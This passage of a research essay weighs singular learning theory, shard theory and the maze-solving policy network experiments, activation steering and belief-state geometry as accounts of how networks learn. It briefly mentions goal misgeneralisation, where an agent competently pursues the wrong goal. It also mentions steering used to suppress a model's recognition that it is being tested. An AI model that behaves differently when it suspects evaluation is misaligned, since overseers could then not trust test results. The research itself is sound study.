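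One of Vaintrob's two main examples is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime p. Researchers often use this task to study grokking. Vaintrob cites an analysis that uses mean-field theory, in which physicists replace the influence of all the other parts of a system on each part with an average. It goes as follows:

- Each neuron's input weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution.
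- Single neurons are therefore erratic, but with enough of them the errors average out and the network's answers are approximately right.
- To a first approximation, the free energy is the number of neurons times a constant, which comes from an integral over the whole distribution.

No single solution dominates that integral, so a singularity doesn't determine the free energy. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the prediction.

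In SLT, λ is always a rational number, and the mean-field constant isn't, but no measurement could detect that difference. Growth in proportion to the number of neurons doesn't separate the theories either. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives a typical λ of K(3p − 1)/2 for a small network with K neurons on the same task, so each neuron adds 79 when p = 53. The theories can differ in the size of the constant and in whether the estimate settles down as the data increase. Vaintrob says the estimate doesn't settle down as SLT predicts in the cases people care about.

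Sudden switches can also be explained without singular learning theory. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) connects grokking in modular addition to an abrupt phase transition, using a different theory of how networks learn features.

Vaintrob's other example is a network that multiplies two trained matrices to approximate a target matrix M. Engineers do something similar in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune large models. How a Bayesian learner behaves here depends only on M's singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each of its independent directions. Vaintrob has an exact formula to compare with SLT's. The two agree if some singular values are exactly zero and n, the number of examples, is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest of the others. Lakkapragada tested a case like this, using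 100-by-100 matrices of exact rank r, where the theory gives

λ = r(200 − r)/2 = 100r − 0.5r²

The main terms of the curve that best fitted the estimates were 87r − 0.43r², which is fairly close.

In trained networks, however, most singular values shrink gradually. The i-th is roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α = 0.4, the 100th is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. Applying SLT requires a cutoff, such as treating the first hundred as clearly different from zero and the rest as zero, and both approximations are poor. As the data increase, the learner detects more of the small values, so its effective complexity keeps rising instead of settling at one λ. Vaintrob concludes that SLT fails here to first order, and that even its predicted growth rate for free energy is wrong.

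Both examples depend on the same contested assumption. Watanabe's theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed while the data increase without limit. The terms it neglects stay small compared with log n, but they can be very large when there are many parameters. Suppose a network with 3 million parameters has two equally accurate solutions, with λ of 50 and 100. With a million examples, the λ log n term favours the simpler solution by 50 × 13.8, or about 690. If the neglected terms favour the more complex solution by only 0.001 per parameter, their total effect is 3,000. The simpler solution is then favoured overall only when log n exceeds 60, which takes about 10²⁶ examples.

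Murfet responds to such worries by saying that experiments have to settle whether the limit is a good guide, and that he has been pleasantly surprised by how well the formula works with little data. He cited the toy network, where the switch came close to the predicted n = 601. But that network has only 18 parameters, so it had more than 30 examples per parameter. Vaintrob already accepts SLT in that regime, and its success there is weak evidence that it works for a transformer with 3 million parameters.

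Vaintrob's matrix example has weaknesses too, since he leaves out much of the mathematics and admits that factorising a matrix may be a poor model of learning in general. He admires Timaeus's experiments but would prefer to call them thermodynamics. If he is right, the measurements are still useful, but they don't support SLT's claims about singularities.

### Many components, each with its own S-curve

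Murfet's sceptic thought a simpler idea explained the stages in the small language model. Some abilities need several parts of a network to be right at once, and learning them produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose a network has to learn a number s as the product of two weights. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other, so while both are tiny, neither changes much. As one grows, it speeds up the other. If the weights start out equal, their product w follows

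dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

From a small starting value w₀, it reaches half of s after a time of about log(s/w₀)/(2s). Three such components, each starting at one millionth, would develop like this:

| Strength (s) | Time to reach halfway | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |

The network nearly finishes learning each component before it starts learning the next one quickly, so the total loss falls in three steps with plateaus between them. The calculation doesn't involve a posterior or free energy.

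*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that networks without nonlinear units learn this way from very small starting weights, picking up the singular values of their target one at a time, the largest first. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise in SGD doesn't fundamentally change the pattern. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers haven't fully established whether the same dynamics explain how attention heads specialise in real transformers.

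The sceptic applied the idea to the language model. The model can't learn common phrases until it uses information about word order, and it can't continue repeated patterns until an attention head attends to the previous token. Its abilities therefore appear in the order in which their parts become available.

On this account, complexity should also rise as the loss falls. In the linear networks, the rank goes up at each drop in loss. For 100-by-100 matrices, the formula gives a λ of 99.5 at rank 1, 198 at rank 2 and 295.5 at rank 3. Elliott and colleagues called the same pattern in their gridworld "opposing staircases". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many earlier researchers had seen loss fall between plateaus while a measure of complexity, such as rank, rose. The gridworld result therefore doesn't strongly favour SLT over the component account.

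The two accounts do differ elsewhere.

| Question | Separate components | SLT |
|---|---|---|
| What determines when a stage begins? | The strength of the component, the size of the starting weights and whether its parts are ready | The amount of data |
| What does the network learn first? | Strong components, and those that others need | Simple, inaccurate solutions before complex, accurate ones |
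| Can complexity fall while the loss stays level? | Only with an added assumption, such as a training penalty that wears away unused weights | Yes, but only with an added assumption about what held the network at the complex solution |

Wang and colleagues treat falling complexity as evidence against any account in which networks only grow more complex. They compare the fall to a child's brain pruning synapses it had overproduced. But each theory needs additional assumptions to explain the falls, so the falls are weaker evidence for SLT than they first appear.

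Both accounts are also compatible with a smooth loss curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen frequently throughout training, but averaging everything into one loss hides them. These breakthroughs resemble the many tiny transitions the sceptic expected.

### Simpler measures of the same stages

Researchers might be able to see the stages without the LLC. One alternative is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature in every direction, which is different from what the LLC measures. If the loss is aw₁² + bw₂², doubling a and b doubles the trace but leaves the LLC, λ, at 1. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have zero curvature at the origin, but λ is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second.

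Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries in their regression transformer. For part of training, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising. In the small language model, Wang and colleagues found that the Hessian trace marked the first and third stage boundaries but not the second, and that it kept rising after the LLC had mostly levelled off. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian, gave a similar but noisier curve.

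Hoogland and colleagues had used the LLC to define the boundaries, so no other measure could have found more of them than the LLC did. The ordinary loss curve clearly shows two of the regression transformer's four boundaries, more than the Hessian does. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to define the boundaries without the LLC, for example by when a known circuit forms.

Many competing measures track grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists several, including how sparse the useful weights are and how finely the network divides its input space into regions where it behaves linearly. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that measures based on the sharpness of the loss surface capture the suddenness of grokking in arithmetic modulo 97. The finding in *A Basin-Selection Perspective* that the LLC also tracks the onset of generalisation therefore gives little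 support to SLT in particular. SLT does offer a reason why the network should eventually settle on the general rule, while *Two Speeds of Learning* argues that the other measures on its list come with no wider theory of why generalisation is delayed.

### Why networks generalise

A neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new images, whereas a polynomial of degree 500,000 that fits 50,000 data points will probably be useless on new ones. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that SLT doesn't explain this difference, because its theorems cover both kinds of model. The theorems imply a preference for solutions with a low λ, but whether those solutions are simple functions depends on how the parameters encode functions.

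Skalse illustrated this with a polynomial of degree four, whose five coefficients are products of one to five parameters each. That example doesn't quite work, because λ is 5/2 whichever of these polynomials generates the data. A simple example that does work is f(x) = (1 + u³)x⁴, where u is the only parameter. At u = 0 the function is x⁴, the loss nearby grows like u⁶, and λ = 1/6. At u = −1 the function is zero everywhere, and λ = 1/2. In this model, x⁴ has a lower λ than the zero function, so it is simpler by SLT's measure.

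Murfet agreed that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting of a particular model's parameters, which isn't the same as the length of the shortest program for the function. He then split the puzzle in two. SLT comes close, he thinks, to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. Its formula for the expected error on new data is roughly

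error = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is another quantity from SLT. Ignoring ν, 500,000 independent parameters give a λ of 250,000, which adds 5 to the error when n = 50,000. If λ were 500, it would add only 0.01.

Murfet conceded that SLT gave no deep reason why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and he accepted that some writing about it had misled readers on this point. He saw SLT's value in explaining phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training. Since then, *A Basin-Selection Perspective* has derived formulas for λ in small nonlinear networks that learn modular addition, comparing memorising solutions with general ones. This is a start on explaining when and why λ is low, though for a very simple task.

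Skalse's explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's parameter space, so a function that needs ten more bits to describe takes up about a thousandth as much. SGD then picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. Skalse grants that this approach offers no easy way to study phase transitions, and thinks SLT might explain grokking well. The two sides therefore disagree little about the stage experiments, but those experiments don't support the wider claim that SLT explains generalisation.

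### Predicting how long a transition takes

Lakkapragada also tried to predict the timing of transitions with an idea from chemistry. In the Arrhenius equation, the rate of a reaction falls exponentially as the energy barrier between the two states gets higher. Lakkapragada's version for networks was

r ∝ exp(β × ΔF)

where r is the number of training steps between memorising and grokking, ΔF is the difference in free energy between those two points, and β depends on settings such as the learning rate.

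To test this, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, each on a random 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. Only 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of r tended to fall as ΔF rose, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive β. A second test used 60 copies of the toy network that arranges arrows in polygons. There the slope was upward, but it became downward when Lakkapragada detected transitions with a cruder method. Lakkapragada considers this second test inconclusive.

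Even a clean result would have revealed little about SLT, because the free energy formula describes the solutions and not the barrier between them. The height of a barrier can't be inferred from the difference in free energy between its two sides. Diamond, for example, has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but the barrier between them is so high that diamonds last. After a failed test, a defender of SLT could therefore blame the borrowed equation. The test also left out the two-thirds of networks that hadn't grokked, which may include those that would have taken longest to do so. Lakkapragada names measuring the barriers as a next step.

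*A Basin-Selection Perspective* avoids the problem by using SLT only to determine which solution the posterior prefers and attributing the timing to training dynamics. This division is sensible, but it means SLT predicts less about stages, while the component account predicts their timing.

### An experiment that would separate them

As of late 2026, no one seems to have derived conflicting predictions from SLT and a rival account and tested both on the same networks. Researchers could start with the toy network, because its free energies are known. In one set of runs, they would keep the data fixed and shrink the starting weights. Under the component account, reducing the starting weight w₀ from a thousandth to a millionth roughly doubles the wait for a component of strength 1, from 3.5 to 6.9, whereas the posterior in SLT doesn't depend on the starting weights.

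In another set, they would start the network at the hexagon, its more accurate solution, and vary the amount of data. With 300 examples, the free energies favor the pentagon by about 170 to 1, so a network that learns as SLT describes should move from the hexagon to the pentagon, even though its loss would rise. The component account gives no reason to expect the network to unlearn anything. With 1,200 examples, the odds are about 79,000 to 1 for the hexagon, and both accounts predict that the network will stay there. Researchers would have to use ordinary SGD, since adding the right noise makes a network Bayesian by construction. They would also have to fix the length of training and the amount of noise beforehand.

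Neither set of runs would test Vaintrob's objection, because his thermodynamic account also assumes a Bayesian learner. To test it, researchers could train a network on modular addition and vary β in the LLC estimator, which acts like changing the amount of data. If a singularity determines the network's complexity, the estimate should stay at the value SLT's formula gives as β varies over several factors of ten. If the network instead has many nearly flat directions, the estimate should climb, as it would from ¾ to 1 in the example with w₂. Vaintrob suspects that measurements over a wide range of temperatures would show SLT failing. A level estimate at the predicted value would be hard to explain without singularities.

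## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Shard theory is stated only in words, so unlike singular learning theory, it has no formula from which researchers can try to derive predictions. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed the theory from intuitions about how rewards shape a learning system. In 2023, Turner's team tested it on a small network that guides a mouse through a maze.

### What shard theory claims

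When an agent receives a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. Pope and Turner (2022) define a shard as a set of computations that activate in a particular kind of context and exist because of similar rewards in the past. If a mouse always finds its cheese near one corner, it should develop an attraction to cheese that is strong near that corner and weaker elsewhere, and perhaps a separate attraction to the corner itself.

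Filan (2023), interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP, asked whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent objective or have a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. Shard theorists expect something closer to the mishmash, so they doubt that a trained network has a single mesa-objective.

After the maze experiments, Turner listed the claims he had in mind:

- Agents have several goals, each active in certain contexts.
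- Researchers can predict which goal will be active by comparing the present situation with the ones in which the agent earned its past rewards.
- Each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately.

He added that researchers should eventually be able to look at a training schedule and predict which goals will form.

One critic complained that Turner used words like "motivation" without defining them, which made it hard to tell whether shard theory contradicted anything. The theory did not rule out, for example, that a shard was a small agent with its own utility function (a score for how good each outcome is). Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, and described the hypothesis behind his predictions as a set of "somewhat illegible intuitions". But he pointed out that people can grade a prediction even if the reasoning behind it is informal.

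He was right about that, but checking whether the prediction came true doesn't settle how much credit the theory deserves. Murfet's argument about inductive strength applies only to predictions that follow from the theory, and outsiders can't check whether a prediction follows from someone's intuitions.

### The questionnaire

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a small image of the whole maze as input. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching it earned 10 points and ended the game. The network learned to get the cheese nearly every time. Turner's team, which was part of a mentorship programme and had some support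 from the Long-Term Future Fund, studied what the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere.

Team members privately recorded predictions as they worked. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing any results, Turner invited other people to make predictions too. He promised in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), posted as TurnTrout, to share the results whether or not they were impressive. Five people posted answers to a question about the probability that the network had a single mesa-objective, several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either.

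| Respondent | Single objective | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The team concluded that the network had not learned a single goal, and acknowledged that most respondents had expected this. Their answers roughly indicate how risky the prediction was. Suppose shard theory implies a 95% chance of finding no single goal, and people who reject the theory put the chance at 90%, as the typical respondent did. A funder who was 20% confident in shard theory should then become only 21% confident.

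"Several contextually activated goals" was a riskier prediction. The median of the four figures for it is 30%, and if that is what people would expect without shard theory, a clear success would raise the funder's confidence from 20% to 44%. But the questionnaire had no rule for distinguishing this answer from "something weirder", so somebody else could have chosen the other answer after seeing the same behavior. The team had expected one goal for the cheese and another for the corner. When the mouse sometimes stopped well short of the corner, the team at first treated those mazes as exceptions, and only later decided that there were more than two shards.

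Nobody seems to have scored the answers. TurnTrout said the team would post its own answers in a retrospective, but it doesn't appear to have done so. He later said that the team couldn't answer every question and that he had included some only to hide what the team had found. He also said he had not yet carefully reviewed his recorded predictions and reasoning, which he would need to do to work out how much shard theory had helped.

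The questionnaire was therefore a useful test of what outsiders expected, but it did not preregister the team's own predictions. As an improvement, one reader suggested writing down what one expects both if a given assumption holds and if it doesn't. Otherwise, someone who gets a prediction wrong can keep their favorite assumptions and blame another.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The team's main paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023), concentrated on mazes with a decision square, the place where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. The team ran the mouse through 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training area. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

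They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from three distances whether the mouse would get the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese as each distance increased.

| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner | 75.9% |
| Walk from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
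| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

Mini and colleagues take this predictability as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. But simple habits would be predictable too. If the mouse followed the rule "head up and to the right, unless there is cheese nearby", an observer could predict its choices from the same distances without attributing any goals to it.

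The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Shard theory explains this easily, because all the rewards in training came from cheese near the corner. The ordinary expectation that a network works best on inputs like the ones it trained on also explains it easily. Respondent 4 had given a 90% chance that cheese closer to the corner would attract the mouse more, and respondent 3 had described the same pattern without giving a probability, but neither gave shards as the reason.

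The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese provides a better test of shard theory. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking whether this distance affects the mouse's behavior after controlling for path length. He expected it would, because a maze where the cheese looks close resembles the situations in which cheese-seeking was rewarded. For an agent that simply plans ahead, only the number of steps should matter.

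Suppose such a planner values the cheese at c and the corner at k, and has to choose one of them. The cheese is d_c steps away and the corner is d_k steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the planner chooses the cheese when

c · γ^(d_c) > k · γ^(d_k)

or, equivalently, when

d_k − d_c > log(k/c) / log(1/γ)

If the corner is worth twice as much as the cheese and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 6.6. The planner therefore goes for the cheese whenever the corner is at least seven steps further away, regardless of the straight-line distance.

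Turner's prediction came out with the right sign, but the evidence for it is weak. Dropping the straight-line distance from the regression lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of roughly 1,050. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on 13 networks with different training areas, and the effect was zero or had the wrong sign in four of them. They still conclude that visual closeness to cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. Turner said in the follow-up analysis that he would no longer make this a headline result.

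Respondent 1, who had already heard a little about the results, also expected straight-line distance to matter. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image, and the respondent thought this would make it easy for the network to learn to approach nearby cheese wherever it was. Even a strong effect of straight-line distance would therefore have been evidence for shard theory over a planner, but not over learned habits.

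### The variable the team dropped

The team's first analysis had included a fourth distance, the straight line from the decision square to the 5×5 training area in the corner. The further the decision square was from this area, the more likely the mouse was to choose the cheese. Using shard reasoning, the team had expected the reverse, because a distant decision square looks less like the situations in which the mouse earned its rewards.

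A reader warned that regression can give misleading results, even the wrong sign, when its variables are closely related, as these were. For example, the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. In the follow-up, the team kept only variables that predicted the outcome on their own and had the same sign when combined with the others. The fourth distance failed both tests, and the team set it aside as a statistical artefact.

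The rule was a reasonable precaution, but it may have removed a real effect. In the planner's formula, a longer walk to the corner makes the cheese more attractive. The team found an effect in this direction puzzling, and another reader pointed out that it looked like a simple matter of effort. The effect could easily reverse if we look only at the distance to the corner. In large mazes, the decision square tends to be far from the corner, but the cheese tends to be far away too, which makes the mouse less likely to get it.

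Another of the team's regressions points the same way. The mazes have no loops, so the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. Its length is

walk from cheese to corner = walk from decision square to cheese + walk from decision square to corner

When the team added the walk from the cheese to the corner as a fourth variable, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, more than twice the gain from the straight-line distance. The new variable had a positive effect. Because the regression already held the walk from the decision square to the cheese fixed, the new variable could vary only through the walk from the decision square to the corner. The positive effect therefore means that a longer walk from that square to the corner favours the cheese, as the planner's formula implies.

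The team saw no intuitive mechanism behind variables like this one and distrusted them because their signs flipped. They may be right to be cautious, because all these distances are related and nobody varied them independently across thousands of mazes. But the statistics don't clearly favour shards over a planner.

| Observation | Shards | Learned habits | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse sometimes ignores the cheese | Expected | Expected | Expected if it also values the corner |
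| Cheese near the corner attracts it more | Expected | Expected | Expected if it plans to visit both |
| A longer walk to the cheese puts it off | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A longer straight line to the cheese also puts it off | Expected | Plausible | Not expected |
| A longer walk to the corner favours the cheese | Not expected | No clear prediction | Expected |

The team itself sketched a planner that might explain the two largest effects. It would receive value every turn for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, discount future value, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that such a model would fit the data in detail, but said it deserved a fair try.

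Turner separately argued that the network must have learned more than "go to the corner", the single goal many people attribute to it because that goal fitted its training. The cheese could be on any open square of the 5×5 area, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. This is a good objection to a careless description, but it doesn't favour shards over habits, because "go to the corner area, then find the cheese" is also a habit, and several respondents had described it in advance.

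### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The experiments on the network's internals bear on Turner's claim that goals consist of separable circuits. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. By moving the cheese and inspecting the grids, the team found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

To check whether these channels affect behaviour by carrying information about the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases. If the cheese was somewhere else, the move changed in 40%. So the channels mostly carry information about where the cheese is, though they seem to carry something else as well.

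The results were less impressive when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Swapping in the 11 channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it wasn't. For 11 other random channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner thought the difference would have been larger if the team's hypothesis were entirely correct. He also suspected that the average hid a few large changes at important squares.

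The team then tried to steer the mouse by changing a single activation in channel 55, where the cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6. When they set the activation to 5.5, the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This was the project's most striking result, but Turner had been too excited to write down a prediction beforehand.

The paper measures success by the probability that the mouse takes each correct step on the direct path to the target, combined as a geometric mean:

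P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, the average probability of a correct step was 0.647 when editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 when editing all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of walking a ten-step path without a pause or wrong turn, although it can recover from mistakes. Steering worked best for targets near the usual route to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated that it succeeded about half the time for targets in the top-left of the maze and 14% of the time for those in the bottom-right. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

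In another experiment, the team recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". It then subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved. At the decision square, the median probability of heading for the cheese fell from 81% to 3%, a reduction of 96%. The respondents did well on a similar question in the questionnaire. The three who answered in full gave probabilities of 50% to 70% that an edit could cut cheese-getting by at least 90%, and 25% to 60% that one could cut it by at least 99%.

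The team made a second vector that drew the mouse towards the top-right corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which surprised them. This is the best evidence that the influences on the mouse are separable, but it is only partial, because subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner.

### A goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. A reader of the team's first report asked why the channels weren't instead the network's belief about where the cheese is. A taxi driver given the wrong address for a hotel will go to the wrong street while still trying to reach the hotel. Changing channel 55 may similarly mislead the mouse about where the cheese is without changing its goal.

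Much of the team's evidence favours the idea, suggested by team member Peli Grietzer, that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese from the mouse. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector also didn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. It should have done so if the vector encoded desire, but seeing the cheese more clearly wouldn't change the behaviour of a mouse that could already see it.

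Turner replied that motivation has to be made of simpler operations that don't look like motivation on their own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the whole circuit that draws the mouse towards a target, including the record of the target's position. The team also argued that different channels lead to cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, seemed to affect the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

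The reply is reasonable as a definition, but it makes the result much less surprising. The questionnaire asked whether the network stores some influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable way. Respondent 2 answered "like 99%" if detecting the cheese counted, but 15% if the question was about the last stage before the network chooses a move. The team found the kind of thing to which this respondent gave 99%, so the finding would do almost nothing to raise confidence in shard theory. Finding an interpretable goal close to the final decision might have raised it a lot.

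The distinction also matters for safety. In the same discussion, the reader argued that editing beliefs wouldn't give people reliable control over a more capable agent, because an agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways. Turner agreed and said he was more interested in learning how motivations are built, so that developers could choose better training.

Researchers could separate the two interpretations by retraining the mouse to avoid cheese. If the 11 channels encode only a belief about where the cheese is, they should continue to mark its position, and raising an activation in channel 55 should drive the mouse away from the corresponding spot in the maze. If they encode an attraction to cheese, retraining should change or erase what they do. The team's other networks can't distinguish the two interpretations, because all of them learned to seek cheese.

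### Rival accounts and stronger agents

Fabien Roger raised a more general doubt about shard theory. He compared its account of how values form to the design of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in which one part of the network learns to estimate how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to replace that part with a collection of shards. He didn't think this led to different predictions from simply calling that part a neural network.

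The maze results support much of Roger's doubt. Anyone who expects networks to learn a patchwork of habits would have expected the mouse to switch predictably between the cheese and the corner. To improve on that account, shard theory would have to yield more specific predictions, such as which shards a given training schedule produces and how strongly each one responds to distance. Turner's comparison of straight-line and walking distance was a step in this direction.

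Other critics thought the network was too simple to reveal much about advanced agents. One expected that as agents become more capable, we will reach a point, at or below human level, where we can predict their behaviour better by treating them as consistent planners than as bundles of shards. Turner disagreed. He thought the shard view already worked better for humans and for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. He also said that a shard-based agent can reason about consequences without optimising one fixed objective in every situation.

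Turner and the critic discussed a test using DreamerV3, a more powerful learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment. The original mouse got the cheese in about 70% of unfamiliar mazes. The critic would have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 mouse with the same training would succeed in more than 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would succeed in more than 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

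This bet would have tested the two people's forecasts better than their theories, because a mouse that nearly always gets the cheese could be either a planner or a mouse with a cheese shard that is active everywhere. Turner thought the outcome would make little difference to the case for shards in language models. A more useful test would offer the mouse two rewards and check whether its choices remain consistent as it moves. A planner that prefers the cheese at one square should still prefer it after taking a step towards it, whereas a mouse with shards might switch to the other reward, because each step changes what it sees. The team suspected that its mouse was inconsistent in this way, but the team's regression covered only one square per maze and so couldn't show it.

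### Activation steering

The project's main legacy is the technique behind the cheese vector. In January 2023, after seeing the vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% probability that similar vector arithmetic could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% in early March because other vectors had failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65% a few days later after further results.

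His group then steered the language model GPT-2 by adding the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, and later did much the same with Llama 2. Other researchers developed related methods at about the same time, and activation steering grew into a small research field. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had amplified an internal feature for it. Turner claimed credit for foreseeing the importance of such methods and called this his most successful prediction.

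By 2025 developers were using steering in safety tests. Anthropic, for example, suppressed internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, to see whether the model would still behave well. Steering has been less effective for everyday control. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, telling a model what to do worked better than any of the steering methods. Shard theory attracted less attention over time. In *d0themath's shortform*, d0themath recalls it as one of many frameworks that competed to explain AI just after ChatGPT became popular.

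Turner's forecast was specific, dated and riskier than anything in the maze statistics, and many of his colleagues were incredulous. But neither the forecast nor the research that preceded it required the idea of shards. Turner generalised the forecast from an experiment, which was inspired by other researchers' work on finding a direction for truth inside language models. Mini and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper that had already extracted steering vectors from language models.

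Steering would probably work even if shard theory were false. It requires only that the network store information in a form that later layers use. A planner with a single goal would also change course if somebody hid the cheese from it. Suppose steering had an 80% chance of working if shard theory is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Its success would then raise confidence in the theory from 20% to about 22%.

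Turner said he wouldn't have tried the project without shard theory, and that it helped him reach the truth faster. A theory can be useful in this way and still be wrong. Johannes Kepler wanted better astronomical data partly to support his idea that five regular solids determine the spacing of the planets. The data led him to discover that planets move in ellipses, which didn't support that idea. A funder could similarly count activation steering as evidence that Turner has good judgement about which experiments to try, without becoming more confident that AI systems have shards.

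## Two comparison cases: belief-state geometry and goal misgeneralisation

Unlike shard theory, computational mechanics has equations that let researchers calculate a detailed pattern in advance and then look for it inside a network, but the pattern has little to do with any danger from AI. Learned-optimisation theory's prediction is loose, but it concerns a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal, which is one of the failures safety researchers most want to prevent.

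### Inferring a hidden state

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They found that predicting a sequence can be harder than generating it, because the predictor has only the output and must infer what the generator is doing.

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one that endlessly repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Its three hidden states are "0 next", "1 next" and "toss next".

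Suppose an observer knows the pattern but not the generator's place in it, so each state has probability 1/3. Then a 1 appears. It came either from "1 next", which always emits a 1, or from "toss next", which does so half the time. The first is twice as likely, so the generator is now in "toss next" with probability 2/3 and "0 next" with probability 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the toss, so the generator is now certain to be in "0 next". If the second symbol is a 0, "0 next" and "1 next" are equally likely.

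The observer's three probabilities make up a belief state. Bayes' rule updates it after each token x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief state, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of each move that emits x, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, so a good predictor has to keep track of more than its next prediction. For example, an observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that a toss comes next, while an observer who has seen 1 and then 0 is undecided between "0 next" and "1 next". Both should give the next token an even chance of being 1. But the first observer knows that the token after that will be 0, while the second should give it a 3/4 chance of being 1.

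### A fractal calculated before training

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. The 0-1-R generator produces only a handful of points. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a generator called Mess3, which has hidden states A, B and C and a token for each. At each step, it has a 0.9 probability of staying in its current state and a 0.05 probability of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the token for the state it is in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

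| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
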